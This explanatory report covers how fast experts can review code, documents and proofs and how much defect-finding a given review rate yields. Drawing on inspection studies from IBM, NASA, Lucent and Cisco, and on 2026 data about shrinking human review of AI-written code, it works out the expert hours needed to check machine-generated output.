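# How fast experts can check code, documents, text and proofs, and what that implies for checking machine-generated work

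## What is a review rate, and how does it turn into expert hours?

A review rate is the amount of work one reviewer examines in an hour. Programmers measure it in lines of code, lawyers in documents, and editors in words or pages. An artifact is any finished piece of work that someone submits for checking, such as a code change, a contract, a manuscript or a proof. Dividing an artifact's size by the review rate gives the hours of skilled labour needed to check it, which is why trades that depend on checking have kept such figures for decades.

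The question has become urgent because AI systems now produce code, text and proofs faster than people can read them. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. They concede that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read every line. They warn that "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it, and they say code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. The report is a company's account of itself, and it gives no estimate of the hours involved. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*,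 argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. In the open-source AI projects they studied, reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to less than half their early-2024 level by June 2026.

### Rate and yield

The Software Engineering Institute (2005), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines review rate as the size of product reviewed per hour, and review yield as the percentage of a program's defects that the review finds. A defect is a fault that the author should correct.

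A review rate is almost useless without its yield, the share of defects the reviewer finds. Suppose two reviewers check code with ten defects in every thousand lines. The first reads 200 lines an hour and finds 60% of the defects, or six defects in five hours. The second reads 1,000 lines an hour and finds 15%. The second reviewer is five times as fast and finds more defects per hour (1.5 against 1.2), but leaves 8.5 out of every ten defects in the code.

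Real inspection records show a roughly similar pattern. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, gathered data on 2,529 inspections from 81 NASA projects. An inspection is a formal review with assigned roles, individual preparation, a meeting and a record of the defects. NASA recommends a range for the page rate, the number of pages a team covers per hour of meeting. Inspections within the range found 13.8 defects on average, against 6.5 for the rest. They also found more defects per page, but they took more effort and found fewer defects per hour of effort. However, some inspections outside the range may have been too slow rather than too fast. In the data from 1995 onwards, the difference nearly disappears (4.4 defects against 4.1), though only 23 of those later inspections kept to the range.

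Yield is much harder to measure than rate. Measuring the rate takes only a clock and a line counter, but measuring the yield requires the total number of defects, including those nobody found. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) faced this problem in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, which studied professional developers working on a compiler at Lucent Technologies. The most accurate method they could think of was to follow the code through testing and into use, and count the defects that surfaced. That total is available only long after the project has ended, and it may still miss some defects. They also had to decide what counted as a defect, and they excluded reports about coding style and reports that called for no change. A study that used a different rule would get a different yield from the same inspection.

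### The formula for hours

The hours for a batch of work follow from a short formula:

H = f × p × S / r + o

H is the total number of reviewer-hours, the hours of work summed over all reviewers. S is the size of the batch, f is the fraction examined, p is the number of people who read that fraction, r is each reader's rate, and o is the overhead of setup, meetings and rechecking. Suppose two people each read all of a 10,000-line batch at 200 lines an hour, and overhead adds 20 hours. The reading takes 1 × 2 × 10,000 / 200 = 100 hours, so the total is 120 hours.

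The arithmetic is trivial. The mistakes come from what people put into it.

The first mistake to avoid is using the size of the whole codebase for S instead of the size of the changes. Porter and colleagues describe a typical release of Lucent's 5ESS telephone switch as adding or changing about half a million lines on a base of five million, so using the base would make the estimate ten times too large. If four readers each read all the changes at 200 lines an hour, the review still takes 10,000 reviewer-hours before any overhead. The fraction f can also drop below one without anybody deciding to sample. The Lucent compiler had over 55,000 new lines and another 10,000 reused from a prototype. The organization's standard procedure was to leave reused code uninspected, so f was about 0.85 for the finished system. Deliberate sampling can make f much lower, but it reduces confidence by an amount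 that depends on the batch.

The rate r has to be the rate of one reader, and published figures, such as NASA's page rate, often are not. If five people each prepare for an hour and then cover 30 pages in a one-hour meeting, the page rate is 30 pages per hour, but the team has spent ten reviewer-hours, or one for every three pages. Entering r = 30 and p = 5 and leaving out the preparation gives five hours for those 30 pages, half the actual total. Entering r = 3 and p = 5 counts the readers twice and gives fifty hours.

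Overhead (o) is the vaguest term. Shull and Seaman's effort figures include preparation and meetings but not rework, which few of the inspections reported. Overhead also isn't really constant, because each extra person in an hour-long meeting adds an hour. In most estimates, though, uncertainty about the review rate (r) causes more error than uncertainty about overhead. With everything else in the example unchanged, raising the rate from 100 to 400 lines an hour cuts the estimate from 220 hours to 70.

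### Reviewer-hours and elapsed time

H measures expert labour in hours, so it does not give the date of a decision. Elapsed time is the calendar time from submission to decision, and most of it is usually spent waiting.

Expert hours and elapsed time differ even when nobody has to wait. The Software Engineering Institute separates task hours, which people spend on the defined work, from working hours, which also include e-mail and unrelated meetings. If each of the two readers in the example can spend four task hours a day, each reader's 60 hours will take 15 working days.

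Porter and colleagues measured both quantities in 88 inspections over 18 months. They logged each step from when a piece of code was ready until its author made the last repair, including when each reviewer started and finished preparing, and called the whole span the inspection interval. Part of the interval was work, and the rest was waiting, because people had more urgent things to do or could not find a common time to meet. They randomly assigned code to teams of one, two or four reviewers, had a second team inspect some of it, and in some cases made the author repair the known defects before the second team began. None of this had a significant effect on how well the inspections detected defects, but certain combinations greatly lengthened the interval. A review plan that requires an acceptable number of reviewer-hours can therefore still cause long delays.

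Mixing up the two kinds of hours can also spoil data. Shull and Seaman noticed that the total effort recorded for some NASA inspections was less than the meeting length times the number of people present, which is impossible. Some NASA centres had been entering reviewer-hours in the field for meeting length. The recommended page rate had seemed to help in both the older and newer inspections, but after the correction, the benefit in the newer ones was no longer statistically significant. Shull and Seaman changed their statistical test at the same time, so the mix-up may not fully explain the different result.

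### What a second reader adds

If one reader finds a share y of the defects, and different readers' misses are independent, then p readers together find

1 − (1 − y)^p

If each reader finds 60% of the defects, the first misses 40% and the second misses 40% of those, so 16% remain and the pair finds 84%. A third reader brings the total to 93.6%. Each additional reader finds far fewer new defects in the same time. If the 10,000 lines in the example contain 100 defects, the first reader finds 60 in 50 hours. The second finds 24 more in another 50 hours, or about two hours per new defect, and the third needs more than five hours per new defect.

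Assuming that readers miss defects independently overstates how much extra readers find, because some defects are hard for everybody. Suppose that half the defects are easy and any reader has a 90% chance of spotting each one, while the other half are subtle and the chance is 30%. One reader still finds 60% on average, but two readers find 99% of the easy defects and only 51% of the subtle ones, or 75% overall. Three readers find 83%, still less than the 84% the formula gives for two. In general, the share that two readers both miss is (1 − y)² plus the variance of the detection chance across defects, here 0.16 + 0.09. Readers who trained together or work from the same checklist may also share blind spots.

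Real readers depart from independence by different amounts on different tasks. People who compile systematic reviews in medicine screen large numbers of abstracts for relevant studies. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* reports results from Gartlehner and colleagues' randomized trial of such screening. Single screeners found 86.6% of the relevant studies and pairs found 97.5%. The independence formula predicts 98.2% for pairs, which is within the trial's margin of error, so it works well here. According to the same source, using one screener saves about 60% of the time. A pair therefore takes about two and a half times as much time as a single screener. If each member reads at the single screener's pace, reading accounts for twice the single screener's time and the rest is overhead.

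Those are averages, though, and individual yields vary widely. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites an earlier review by Waffenschmidt and colleagues in which single screening missed a median of 5% of the relevant studies, with a range from 0 to 58%. A planner who assumes y = 0.95 may therefore have a reader whose yield is only 0.42.

The evidence for code is less clear. The formula predicts a large gain from using four reviewers instead of one, but Porter and colleagues found no significant effect of their treatments in the Lucent experiment. However, they had to measure effectiveness by defects found per thousand lines, which assumes that all code starts out equally faulty. They call this measure inaccurate, so noise could have hidden a real gain.

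They had hoped to do better with capture-recapture, a method that estimates a hidden total from the overlap between two samples. If one reviewer finds 12 defects, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The method failed at Lucent because inspectors often found completely different defects, and with no overlap the formula divides by zero. Chance would produce separate lists if each reviewer had found only a small part of a large number of defects, so a lack of overlap may mean that many remain.

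Too much overlap, by contrast, makes the estimated total too low, so agreement between two readers is weak evidence that few defects remain. In the example with easy and subtle defects, each reader finds 60 of the 100 defects and they have 45 in common, so the estimated total is 80. The readers would conclude that they had each found 75% of the defects, when they had each found only 60%.

### Four depths of checking

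"Reviewed" can mean very different things, and the rates that follow from it differ accordingly. Four depths cover most of the ground.

| Depth | What the reader decides | Usual unit | What a miss looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Which pile an item belongs in, such as relevant or not relevant | Documents per hour | A relevant document in the wrong pile |
| Correcting the surface | Whether spelling, grammar, style and format are right | Words or pages per hour | A misprint in the published text |
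| Finding defects | Whether the artifact does what it should | Lines of code per hour | A fault that appears in testing or in use |
| Certifying correctness | Whether anything is wrong that would undo the result | Hours per paper or proof | A single fatal error |

A rate from one row cannot stand in for a rate from another. A copyeditor can correct the grammar of a false theorem at the usual speed without checking whether the theorem is true. Rates within the same row can also measure different work. The Software Engineering Institute's procedure for reviewing one's own code asks for a complete pass over the program for each category of defect on a checklist, so a programmer who checks five categories and reports 200 lines an hour is reading 1,000 lines an hour on each pass. The institute also distinguishes an inspection, which is a structured team review, from a walkthrough, in which an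 audience hears a presentation of the code and asks questions. Both are called code review, but an hour of one does not achieve the same checking as an hour of the other.

Different parts of one artifact may also need different depths of review. Bodkin and colleagues, who want outside auditors to question AI developers about their own work, would demand a thorough understanding of a system's design and code but only good familiarity with the results of its experiments. Applying the formula to each part at its own rate and adding the results gives an estimate of the total hours.

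Certifying that work is correct takes many more expert hours than finding most of its defects, because the readers have to catch every serious error. Suppose a proof or a program contains five serious errors, and each reader independently has a 60% chance of catching each one. A single reader has an 8% chance of catching all five. Two readers have an 84% chance of catching each error between them, so their chance of catching all five is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42%. Raising that chance to 95% takes five readers, which at the rate in the earlier example means 250 hours of reading for 10,000 lines. If an error is so subtle that each reader has only a 30% chance of catching it, all five will miss it about one time in six.

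## How fast can programmers inspect code and still find its defects?

The 200 lines an hour in the examples above is a real guideline that originated in an IBM procedure. Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described the formal inspection step by step and gave a rate for most steps. Many later studies of review speed test his rates or copy his procedure.

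### Fagan's five steps and what they cost

Fagan recommends a team of four. The moderator, preferably someone from an unrelated project, runs the inspection. The other three are the designer, the coder who turned the design into code, and a tester. They begin once the code compiles cleanly, so nobody spends time on mistakes that the compiler would catch. An error, in Fagan's definition, is any condition that makes the program malfunction or keeps it from producing the expected or specified results. The inspection has five steps:

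1. In the overview, the team learns about the work as a group. Code inspections can skip this step.
2. In preparation, each member studies the code alone, at 125 lines an hour. The purpose is to understand it, although people notice some errors along the way. They also study checklists and a ranking of the error types that recent inspections found most often.
3. In the meeting, one member talks the others through the code at 150 lines an hour, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others ask questions until they recognise an error. The moderator notes its type and whether it is major or minor, and the team moves on without hunting for a solution.
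4. In rework, the author fixes the errors. This takes 16 hours per thousand lines.
5. In the follow-up, the moderator checks that the author has resolved every issue. If rework changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

For 1,000 lines, preparation takes each member 8 hours and the meeting takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. Four people spend 32 + 26.7 = 58.7 person-hours, including the author's time. Rework brings the total to about 75 hours. Fagan puts the whole process at 90 to 100 person-hours, apparently per thousand lines, for both designs and code. His rates for design inspections add up to 99 hours, so that range seems to fit designs better than code, although follow-up and repeat inspections would add to the 75 hours for code.

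The rate r in the formula for hours must combine preparation and the meeting. Each member spends 14.7 hours on 1,000 lines, so r is about 68 lines an hour. A planner who used only the meeting rate of 150 would get 27 reviewer-hours instead of 59.

Fagan allows a team at most two two-hour meetings a day, because he noticed that most teams find fewer errors after two hours and recover after doing something else. At that limit, a team can inspect 600 lines a day, so 1,000 lines take up most of two days' meetings.

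Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, gives a version of Fagan's rules that includes upper limits. Reviewers should prepare at about 100 lines an hour and never above 200, and the meeting should cover about 125 lines an hour and never more than 250. A team of four would need 72 reviewer-hours per thousand lines at the recommended rates and half that, 36, at the limits.

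Fagan describes a systems-programming case in which design and code inspections together found about two-thirds of the errors discovered during development, so code inspection alone found less than that. At Aetna, an insurance company, design and code inspections found 82% of the known errors in a business program of 4,439 lines. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines, unit testing found 8 more, and acceptance testing and six months of use revealed no others.

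Aetna's team also worked much faster. It prepared for the code inspection at 709 lines an hour and covered 539 lines an hour in the meeting. At those speeds, a team of four (Aetna's had three to five people) would spend 13 reviewer-hours per thousand lines instead of 59. The design inspection would take another 11. This doesn't show that speed improves yield, because the program was probably much easier to follow than a piece of an operating system. Fagan expects application programs in general to need less inspection time. The result also comes from a single program, written by two programmers.

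### Does slower reading find more defects?

An operating system and an insurance program differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether inspection speed affects how many defects reviewers find. A better test would compare inspections of similar code at different speeds, and researchers would then track the code long enough to learn which defects the reviewers missed.

*A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) used Bell Labs data from several hundred code inspections and from later testing, which revealed defects the inspectors had missed. The model relates an inspection's effectiveness to the effort spent per thousand lines of code, excluding comments. One of its uses was to set guidelines for preparation effort and inspection speed.

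Effort per thousand lines depends on both the number of readers and their speed. Four people who each read 200 lines an hour spend a total of 20 hours on 1,000 lines, and so does one person who reads 50 lines an hour. A model based only on effort gives the same prediction for both reviews, even though four people might catch different defects than one slower reader.

The clearest figures on how review rate affects the share of defects found come from the Personal Software Process, a training course for professional programmers. Students typically write ten small programs, recording their time and every defect, and review their own designs and code from the seventh program on. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of these records, with 371 and 246 programs. Review rate had a significant effect on the share of defects found,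 even after they allowed for the developer's ability and other features of the process. Programmers who reviewed at the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

Paulk's earlier analysis of data from the same course covered 613 reviews of C programs and 330 reviews of C++ programs. For C, reviews that kept to the guideline found 52% of the defects on average, and faster reviews found 42%. For C++, the figures were 53% and 44%. These are percentages of the defects that eventually came to light, so counting any that were never found would lower all four figures.

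The difference of about ten percentage points is statistically solid but smaller than the guideline's reputation might suggest. Paulk also treated rate as a continuous variable and found that each extra hour per thousand lines was associated with a yield two to four points higher. Slowing down from 200 to 100 lines an hour adds five hours per thousand lines, which would raise yield by 10 to 20 points. In code with 50 defects per thousand lines, inspectors would find five to ten more defects, each taking an extra half hour to an hour. This estimate assumes a linear relationship, which cannot hold indefinitely because yield cannot exceed 100%. Paulk found no speed at which performance clearly improved.

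Individual reviews varied widely. Whether a student had kept to the guideline explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in yield. Using the exact rate and adding ability, program size and coding time raised this to about 10%. Many reviews found all of the defects or none, which can easily happen when a short program has only a few. A planner can use these averages for a large batch of reviews, but they are little help in predicting the result of a single one.

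The students also chose their own reading speeds. Those who read slowly may have been more careful people, and adjusting for ability removes only part of that difference. They were reading code they had just written, so they already knew what it was supposed to do. Someone new to the code has to work that out first, but is less likely to share the author's misunderstandings. The students also reviewed their code before compiling it, so their defects included slips that a compiler would catch automatically. Fagan's teams never saw most of those. A 52% yield in this course is therefore not equivalent to a 52% yield in an IBM inspection.

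The effect of speed is less consistent in design reviews. In Paulk's C data, slower reviews found 67% of the defects and faster ones found 48%. In the C++ data, the figures were 57% and 50%, a difference that could have arisen by chance. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), another study of data from the course, reports that design reviews caught 53% of the defects from the design phase. It concludes that all developers should review their own work because this improves quality at no net increase in cost.

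On professional projects the effect of speed is less consistent. Paulk studied 162 team inspections on a long-running project to maintain software that had to be highly reliable. Inspections that kept to the limit of 250 lines an hour found 61% of the defects on average, and faster ones found 72%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study showed no clear benefit from either speed. Paulk suggests that the project's many other quality controls made up for the weaknesses of any one of them. Another possibility is that experienced teams speed up on simple code, where defects are easier to see.

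He also had data from a pilot project with five programmers and 15 modules. All of its team inspections went faster than 200 lines an hour, but the slower team inspections of designs still found a significantly larger share of the defects. Slower reviews by individual programmers also found a significantly larger share, in both designs and code. Rate had no significant effect in team inspections of code, but with only 13 usable inspections, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

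### Defects per line as a substitute for yield

Most organisations never learn how many defects their reviewers missed. They count the defects found per page or per thousand lines instead, and treat a high count as a sign of an effective review.

*An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) examined 203 inspections from five projects, carried out during the first three years of inspections at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA. Only 34 of them covered source code, and the rest covered requirements, designs and test documents. The laboratory classed a defect as major if it would make the system fail in operation or keep it from meeting a requirement. It classed all others as minor, except for trivial mistakes in grammar and spelling, which it corrected without counting.

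Teams that covered more pages in a meeting found fewer defects per page. Meetings were limited to two hours, so covering more pages generally meant working faster. The drop was steeper for minor defects than for major ones. If that holds elsewhere, counting all defects together overstates how much working faster hurts the detection of major ones.

Differences between types of document may explain part of the drop. The curve Kelly, Sherif and Hops fitted to their data falls from about 1.7 defects per page for requirements documents to about 0.3 for code. If teams inspected more pages per meeting when the material was code, the combined data would show fewer defects per page in meetings that covered more pages, even if speed had no effect.

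The laboratory's records are more useful for estimating staff time. The average inspection had five participants, covered 35 pages and took 27.7 staff hours, including rework. At 38 lines to a page, that is about 21 hours per thousand lines, mostly of documents. Finding a defect took 1.1 hours on average, and fixing and checking it took another half hour. Recent projects at the laboratory had needed 5 to 17 hours to fix each defect in formal testing. Even with the extra hour per defect that slow reading might take, inspection would save time, provided that testing would otherwise have caught the defect.

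NASA later tested its guidance on a much larger collection of inspections. As the previous section described, in the older data, inspections within the recommended page rate found more defects, but in the data from 1995 onwards they found almost no more. Shull and Seaman also plotted inspection speed against several outcomes, but found no obvious natural threshold that could replace the recommended range. They had not yet analysed code separately from other documents, so the NASA figures do not show whether the guidance works better for code.

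Their results on meeting length conflict with Fagan's two-hour limit. The 36 inspections that ran over two hours found 23.6 defects on average, against 7.1 for the shorter ones. The longer inspections also found more defects per page, but fewer per hour of effort. Some of the long meetings may have been several short ones recorded as a single total, which would remove the conflict.

Much of the current advice on code review comes from a study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's conferencing software over ten months. The study covers 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. Reviewers commented on the code in a web tool, which makes the study closer to everyday review of pull requests than to Fagan's inspections. The tool recorded the lines reviewed,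 the hours spent and the defects that reviewers logged. Smart Bear Software, which ran the analysis, sells the tool and so had a commercial interest in showing that lightweight reviews work.

The study's best-known advice is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time and to stay under 500 lines an hour. Reviewers logged far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review exceeded 200 lines, and they also found few when they went fast. According to the article, a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The study's totals give an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum, though a few very large changes may account for much of that average.

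Logged defects per thousand lines can stand in for yield only if the code that people read quickly has as many defects per line as the code they read slowly. That is doubtful, because a 50-line change may be a delicate correction to an algorithm, while a 2,000-line change may be mostly renamed variables and copied files. Even a perfect reviewer would find fewer defects per line in the larger change, and could sensibly read it faster.

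Dividing the number of defects found by the number of lines also creates part of the pattern. If every review found two defects, the rate would be 20 defects per thousand lines for a 100-line change and two for a 1,000-line change. The chart would look the same whether the reviewer of the large change gave up early or the change contained only two defects.

A similar problem affects the speed limit of 500 lines an hour. Defects found per line equal defects found per hour divided by lines reviewed per hour. The article gives about 15 defects an hour as typical. If reviewers kept finding 15 an hour at every speed, they would log 50 defects per thousand lines at 300 lines an hour, 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000. The rate would fall smoothly, with no point at which review stops working. Choosing 500 as the limit would then be a judgment about how many missed defects are acceptable.

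The article takes a low defect count as a sign of poor reviewing in large and fast reviews, but as a sign of clean code when programmers annotated their changes before the review began. About 15% of the reviews had such notes, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those reviews. According to the article, the programmers had already found their own mistakes while writing the notes. It also considers whether the notes made reviewers less critical. The study's analysts read 300 of these reviews and saw reviewers arguing with the notes and looking at other parts of the code. That is reasonable evidence that the reviewers stayed alert, but it also shows that a low count can mean clean code, a possibility the article doesn't allow for when it assumes that large and fast reviews were poor.

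The third piece of advice, to stop after about an hour, does not follow from the other two, although the article presents it as a consequence. A reviewer who reads 400 lines at 100 lines an hour stays within both limits but takes four hours. Justifying short sessions requires evidence about fatigue.

Cisco's limits are still sensible as a ceiling. Very few people can understand unfamiliar code at 1,000 lines an hour, and the result points in the same direction as the classroom data. However, keeping to Cisco's limit of 500 lines an hour does not ensure a high yield, since students working at 200 lines an hour found just over half of the defects in their own programs.

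### Do more reviewers find more?

In nearly all of these studies, people chose the inspection speed and team size, perhaps in response to the code. In the Lucent experiment, Porter and colleagues instead chose the number of reviewers at random, and they drew most of the reviewers by lot from a pool of 11 experienced developers. The typical piece of code had about 300 lines and had already compiled without warnings. Unlike Fagan's inspectors, the reviewers looked for defects during preparation, and they worked without checklists.

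Although the experiment found no significant overall effect on detection, a single reviewer found fewer defects per thousand lines than a team of two. A team of four found no more than a team of two but spent significantly more hours. Porter and colleagues concluded that cutting the usual team from four reviewers to two might save a good deal of effort without reducing effectiveness.

This result is surprising because the reviewers rarely found the same defects. Individuals in teams of four found as many defects during preparation as individuals in teams of two, and the median overlap was zero for both team sizes. Teams of four should therefore have brought about twice as many defects to the meeting. Porter and colleagues suggest that the meetings explain the result. The larger teams dismissed a greater share of the issues members raised, possibly including some real defects, and found no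 more new defects through discussion than the smaller teams did.

Chance is another plausible explanation. Across the whole experiment, the median inspection found 12 defects per thousand lines, or three or four in 300 lines. Thirteen inspections used a single team of four and 26 used a single team of two. With so few defects in each, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of one defect per inspection, a gain of more than a quarter. The comparison with single reviewers rests on only seven inspections, because the researchers then dropped that arrangement as ineffective.

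Adding a second team had a similar effect. Two people who reviewed separately found more defects than one person alone, but did no better than two people on the same team. Two teams of two did no better than one team of two or one team of four. Having the author repair known defects between the two inspections did not reliably help either. For teams of two, it raised the median wait for the meeting from about 10 working days to 20, though only four inspections used this arrangement.

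The median inspection took 22 person-hours per thousand lines, counting preparation and the meeting and including the author's time. Fagan's rates give 59 person-hours for a team of four. Smaller teams explain part of the difference, and a faster pace probably explains the rest. If two reviewers prepared, the author joined them for the meeting, and both steps ran at the same pace, 22 person-hours would correspond to about 230 lines an hour.

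Much of that time went into things other than defects. Of the issues that teams recorded at meetings, 18% were true defects, which required the author to fix a violation of the requirements or design or to improve efficiency. Another 60% concerned readability or coding style, and 22% needed no change. If Porter and colleagues had counted every issue that led to a change, their total would have been more than four times as high. It is therefore unwise to compare defect counts across studies. The Cisco article gives an expected rate of at least 50 defects per thousand lines of new code, and Lucent's figure is 12, but the two may describe code of similar quality.

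Whether to hold a meeting may matter as much as how many people attend. At Fagan's rates, the meeting accounts for 27 of the 59 reviewer-hours. At Lucent, about 30% of the defects first came up in the meeting. Porter and colleagues also cite estimates of 25% from Humphrey and 5% from Votta's study of 50 design inspections. Dropping the meeting might therefore save nearly half the hours and lose between 5% and about 30% of the defects. It would also leave the code's author to deal with the false alarms. At Lucent, meetings removed about a quarter of the issues that reviewers had noted in preparation.

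Evidence from outside the experiment is mixed. On Paulk's maintenance project, the average yield was 57% for teams of four, 78% for teams of six and 64% for teams of eight, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the NASA data, teams of the recommended size found twice as many defects per inspection as other teams (14.0 against 7.0), but fewer per page and fewer per hour of effort. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported that team inspections of code found three times as many defects per page as audits by a single reviewer. All of the audited code was new, compared with only 41% of the code the teams inspected. New code usually has more defects, so the teams' real advantage may have been larger.

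These results support having a second reader, but the case for a third and fourth is much weaker for code. A team with 40 reviewer-hours per thousand lines might do better to have two people read slowly than four people read fast. No study has tested that choice directly; the Lucent experiment varied the number of reviewers but not their speed.

### Rates, yields and hours

The hours in the table cover preparation and any meeting. Only the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's figure also includes rework. The Lucent and Jet Propulsion Laboratory hours come from recorded effort. The others are calculated from the stated rates, with a team of four for Fagan's inspections and Paulk's maintenance project.

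| Study and setting | Lines per hour | Yield | Reviewer-hours per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan, systems code | 125 in preparation, 150 in the meeting | About two-thirds, together with the design inspection | 59 |
| Fagan, Aetna's business program | 709 in preparation, 539 in the meeting | 82%, together with the design inspection | 13, plus 11 for the design inspection |
| Kemerer and Paulk, programmers reviewing their own code | 200 or slower | More than half | 5 or more |
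| Paulk, programmers reviewing their own code | 200 or slower | 52–55% | 5 or more |
| Paulk, programmers reviewing their own code | Faster than 200 | 42–44% | Less than 5 |
| Paulk, team inspections on a maintenance project | 250 or slower in the meeting | 61% | 16 or more for the meeting alone |
| Paulk, team inspections on a maintenance project | Faster than 250 in the meeting | 72% | Less than 16 for the meeting alone |
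| Porter and colleagues, Lucent compiler | About 230 (estimate) | Not measured | 22 (median) |
| Kelly, Sherif and Hops, mostly documents | Not reported; about 35 pages per inspection | Not measured | 21, including rework |
| AgileConnection, Cisco's web-based reviews | Under 500 (advice) | Not measured | More than 2 for each reader |

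## How much human review does code get when machines write most of it?

Most software teams have replaced Fagan's inspections with the lighter routine of pull request review. A pull request is a set of code changes that an author submits for review before merging it into the project. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) contrast the two routines in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Reviewing a pull request requires no meeting. The author or a tool picks the reviewers, usually one or two, who read the changed lines when they have time and comment on them. The author replies or revises the code until the reviewers accept or reject it.

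The changes are also much smaller than the pieces of code in the Lucent experiment, which typically had about 300 lines. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median pull request at one software company in early 2025 changed 35 lines, and nearly a third changed ten or fewer. At the guideline of 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about ten minutes for 35 lines.

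Newman and colleagues list several aims of code review besides finding defects: improving the code, spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines 25,673 pieces of replacement code that human reviewers proposed in 300 open-source projects. A language model classified 79% of them as improvements to working code and only 2% as defect fixes. Reviewers can also point out a defect without writing the fix, so 2% underestimates the share of their attention that goes to defects. Still, the number of review comments clearly doesn't measure how many defects reviewers found.

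Review figures from before AI agents wrote much code give a baseline. In the first three months of 2024, the open-source AI projects studied by Bodkin and colleagues showed no detectable use of coding agents. Excluding a few accounts that submitted changes in bulk, 77% of merged pull requests had a recorded review by a person other than the author. Reviewers wrote about four comments on specific lines per thousand lines changed.

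### A company that doubled its output

The company that He and colleagues studied had several hundred engineers and put no limit on their use of commercial AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

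The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost none at the start to about 90% by the end. The number of developers also grew, so the total volume of pull requests was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them was only 1.5 times as high.

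The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Around half received a human approval with no comment, both before and after. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically.

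The table applies these shares to the growth in volume to show which categories the extra changes fell into. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The figures are approximate.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
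| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

The number of changes that drew a human comment rose only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer commented on about as many changes as before. In monthly records for individuals, the median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled. Nearly all of the growth was in silent approvals and changes that no human reviewed.

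A silent approval may mean that the reviewer read every line and found nothing wrong, or that they approved the change without opening the files. Before the mandate, when the median pull request was 35 lines, many silent approvals were probably reasonable. By April 2026 the median had grown to 61 lines, yet reviewers were approving more changes without comment.

Reviewers seem to have given AI-written code at least as much attention as other code. He and colleagues compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month. They adjusted for size because larger changes attract more review attention, for which they cite a 2018 case study of code review at Google. After the mandate, AI-authored changes were just as likely as others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to a final decision.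 The company decided which changes to label, and the labelled ones may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. But the comparison suggests that human coverage fell because of the volume of changes and the company's new review process, rather than because reviewers skipped code with an AI label.

Delays followed a similar pattern. Before the volume rose, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to final decision. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Delays across all pull requests fell in 2026, but He and colleagues attribute this to the company sending fewer changes through full human review, and they found no sign that it reviewed each change faster.

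This is a single, unusually enthusiastic company. He et al. regard its gain in output as close to the most a firm could expect. A company whose output grew less would strain its reviewers less and might not need to cut human review as much.

### Merge and revert rates

The company's figures show little sign that reviewers were missing many more defects. Its merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of the total. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim that reviewers still find the same share of defects, and the figures could not support that claim.

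The merge rate is a poor measure of code quality because reviewers help determine it. A team that approved everything unread would merge nearly all of its pull requests. When a company relaxes its review, a steady merge rate provides almost no evidence about the quality of the code it merges.

Reverts are more informative, since they happen after the code is in use. But their number depends on three things:

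reverts per change = d × (1 − y) × q

Here d is the number of defects in an average change when the author submits it, y is the yield of the review, and q is the chance that a missed defect leads someone to revert the change. Suppose there is one defect in every two changes, reviewers find 60% of them, and 5% of the rest lead to a revert. That gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one revert per hundred changes. If the yield falls to 20% and q falls to 2.5%, twice as many defects get through, but the revert rate is still 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.01.

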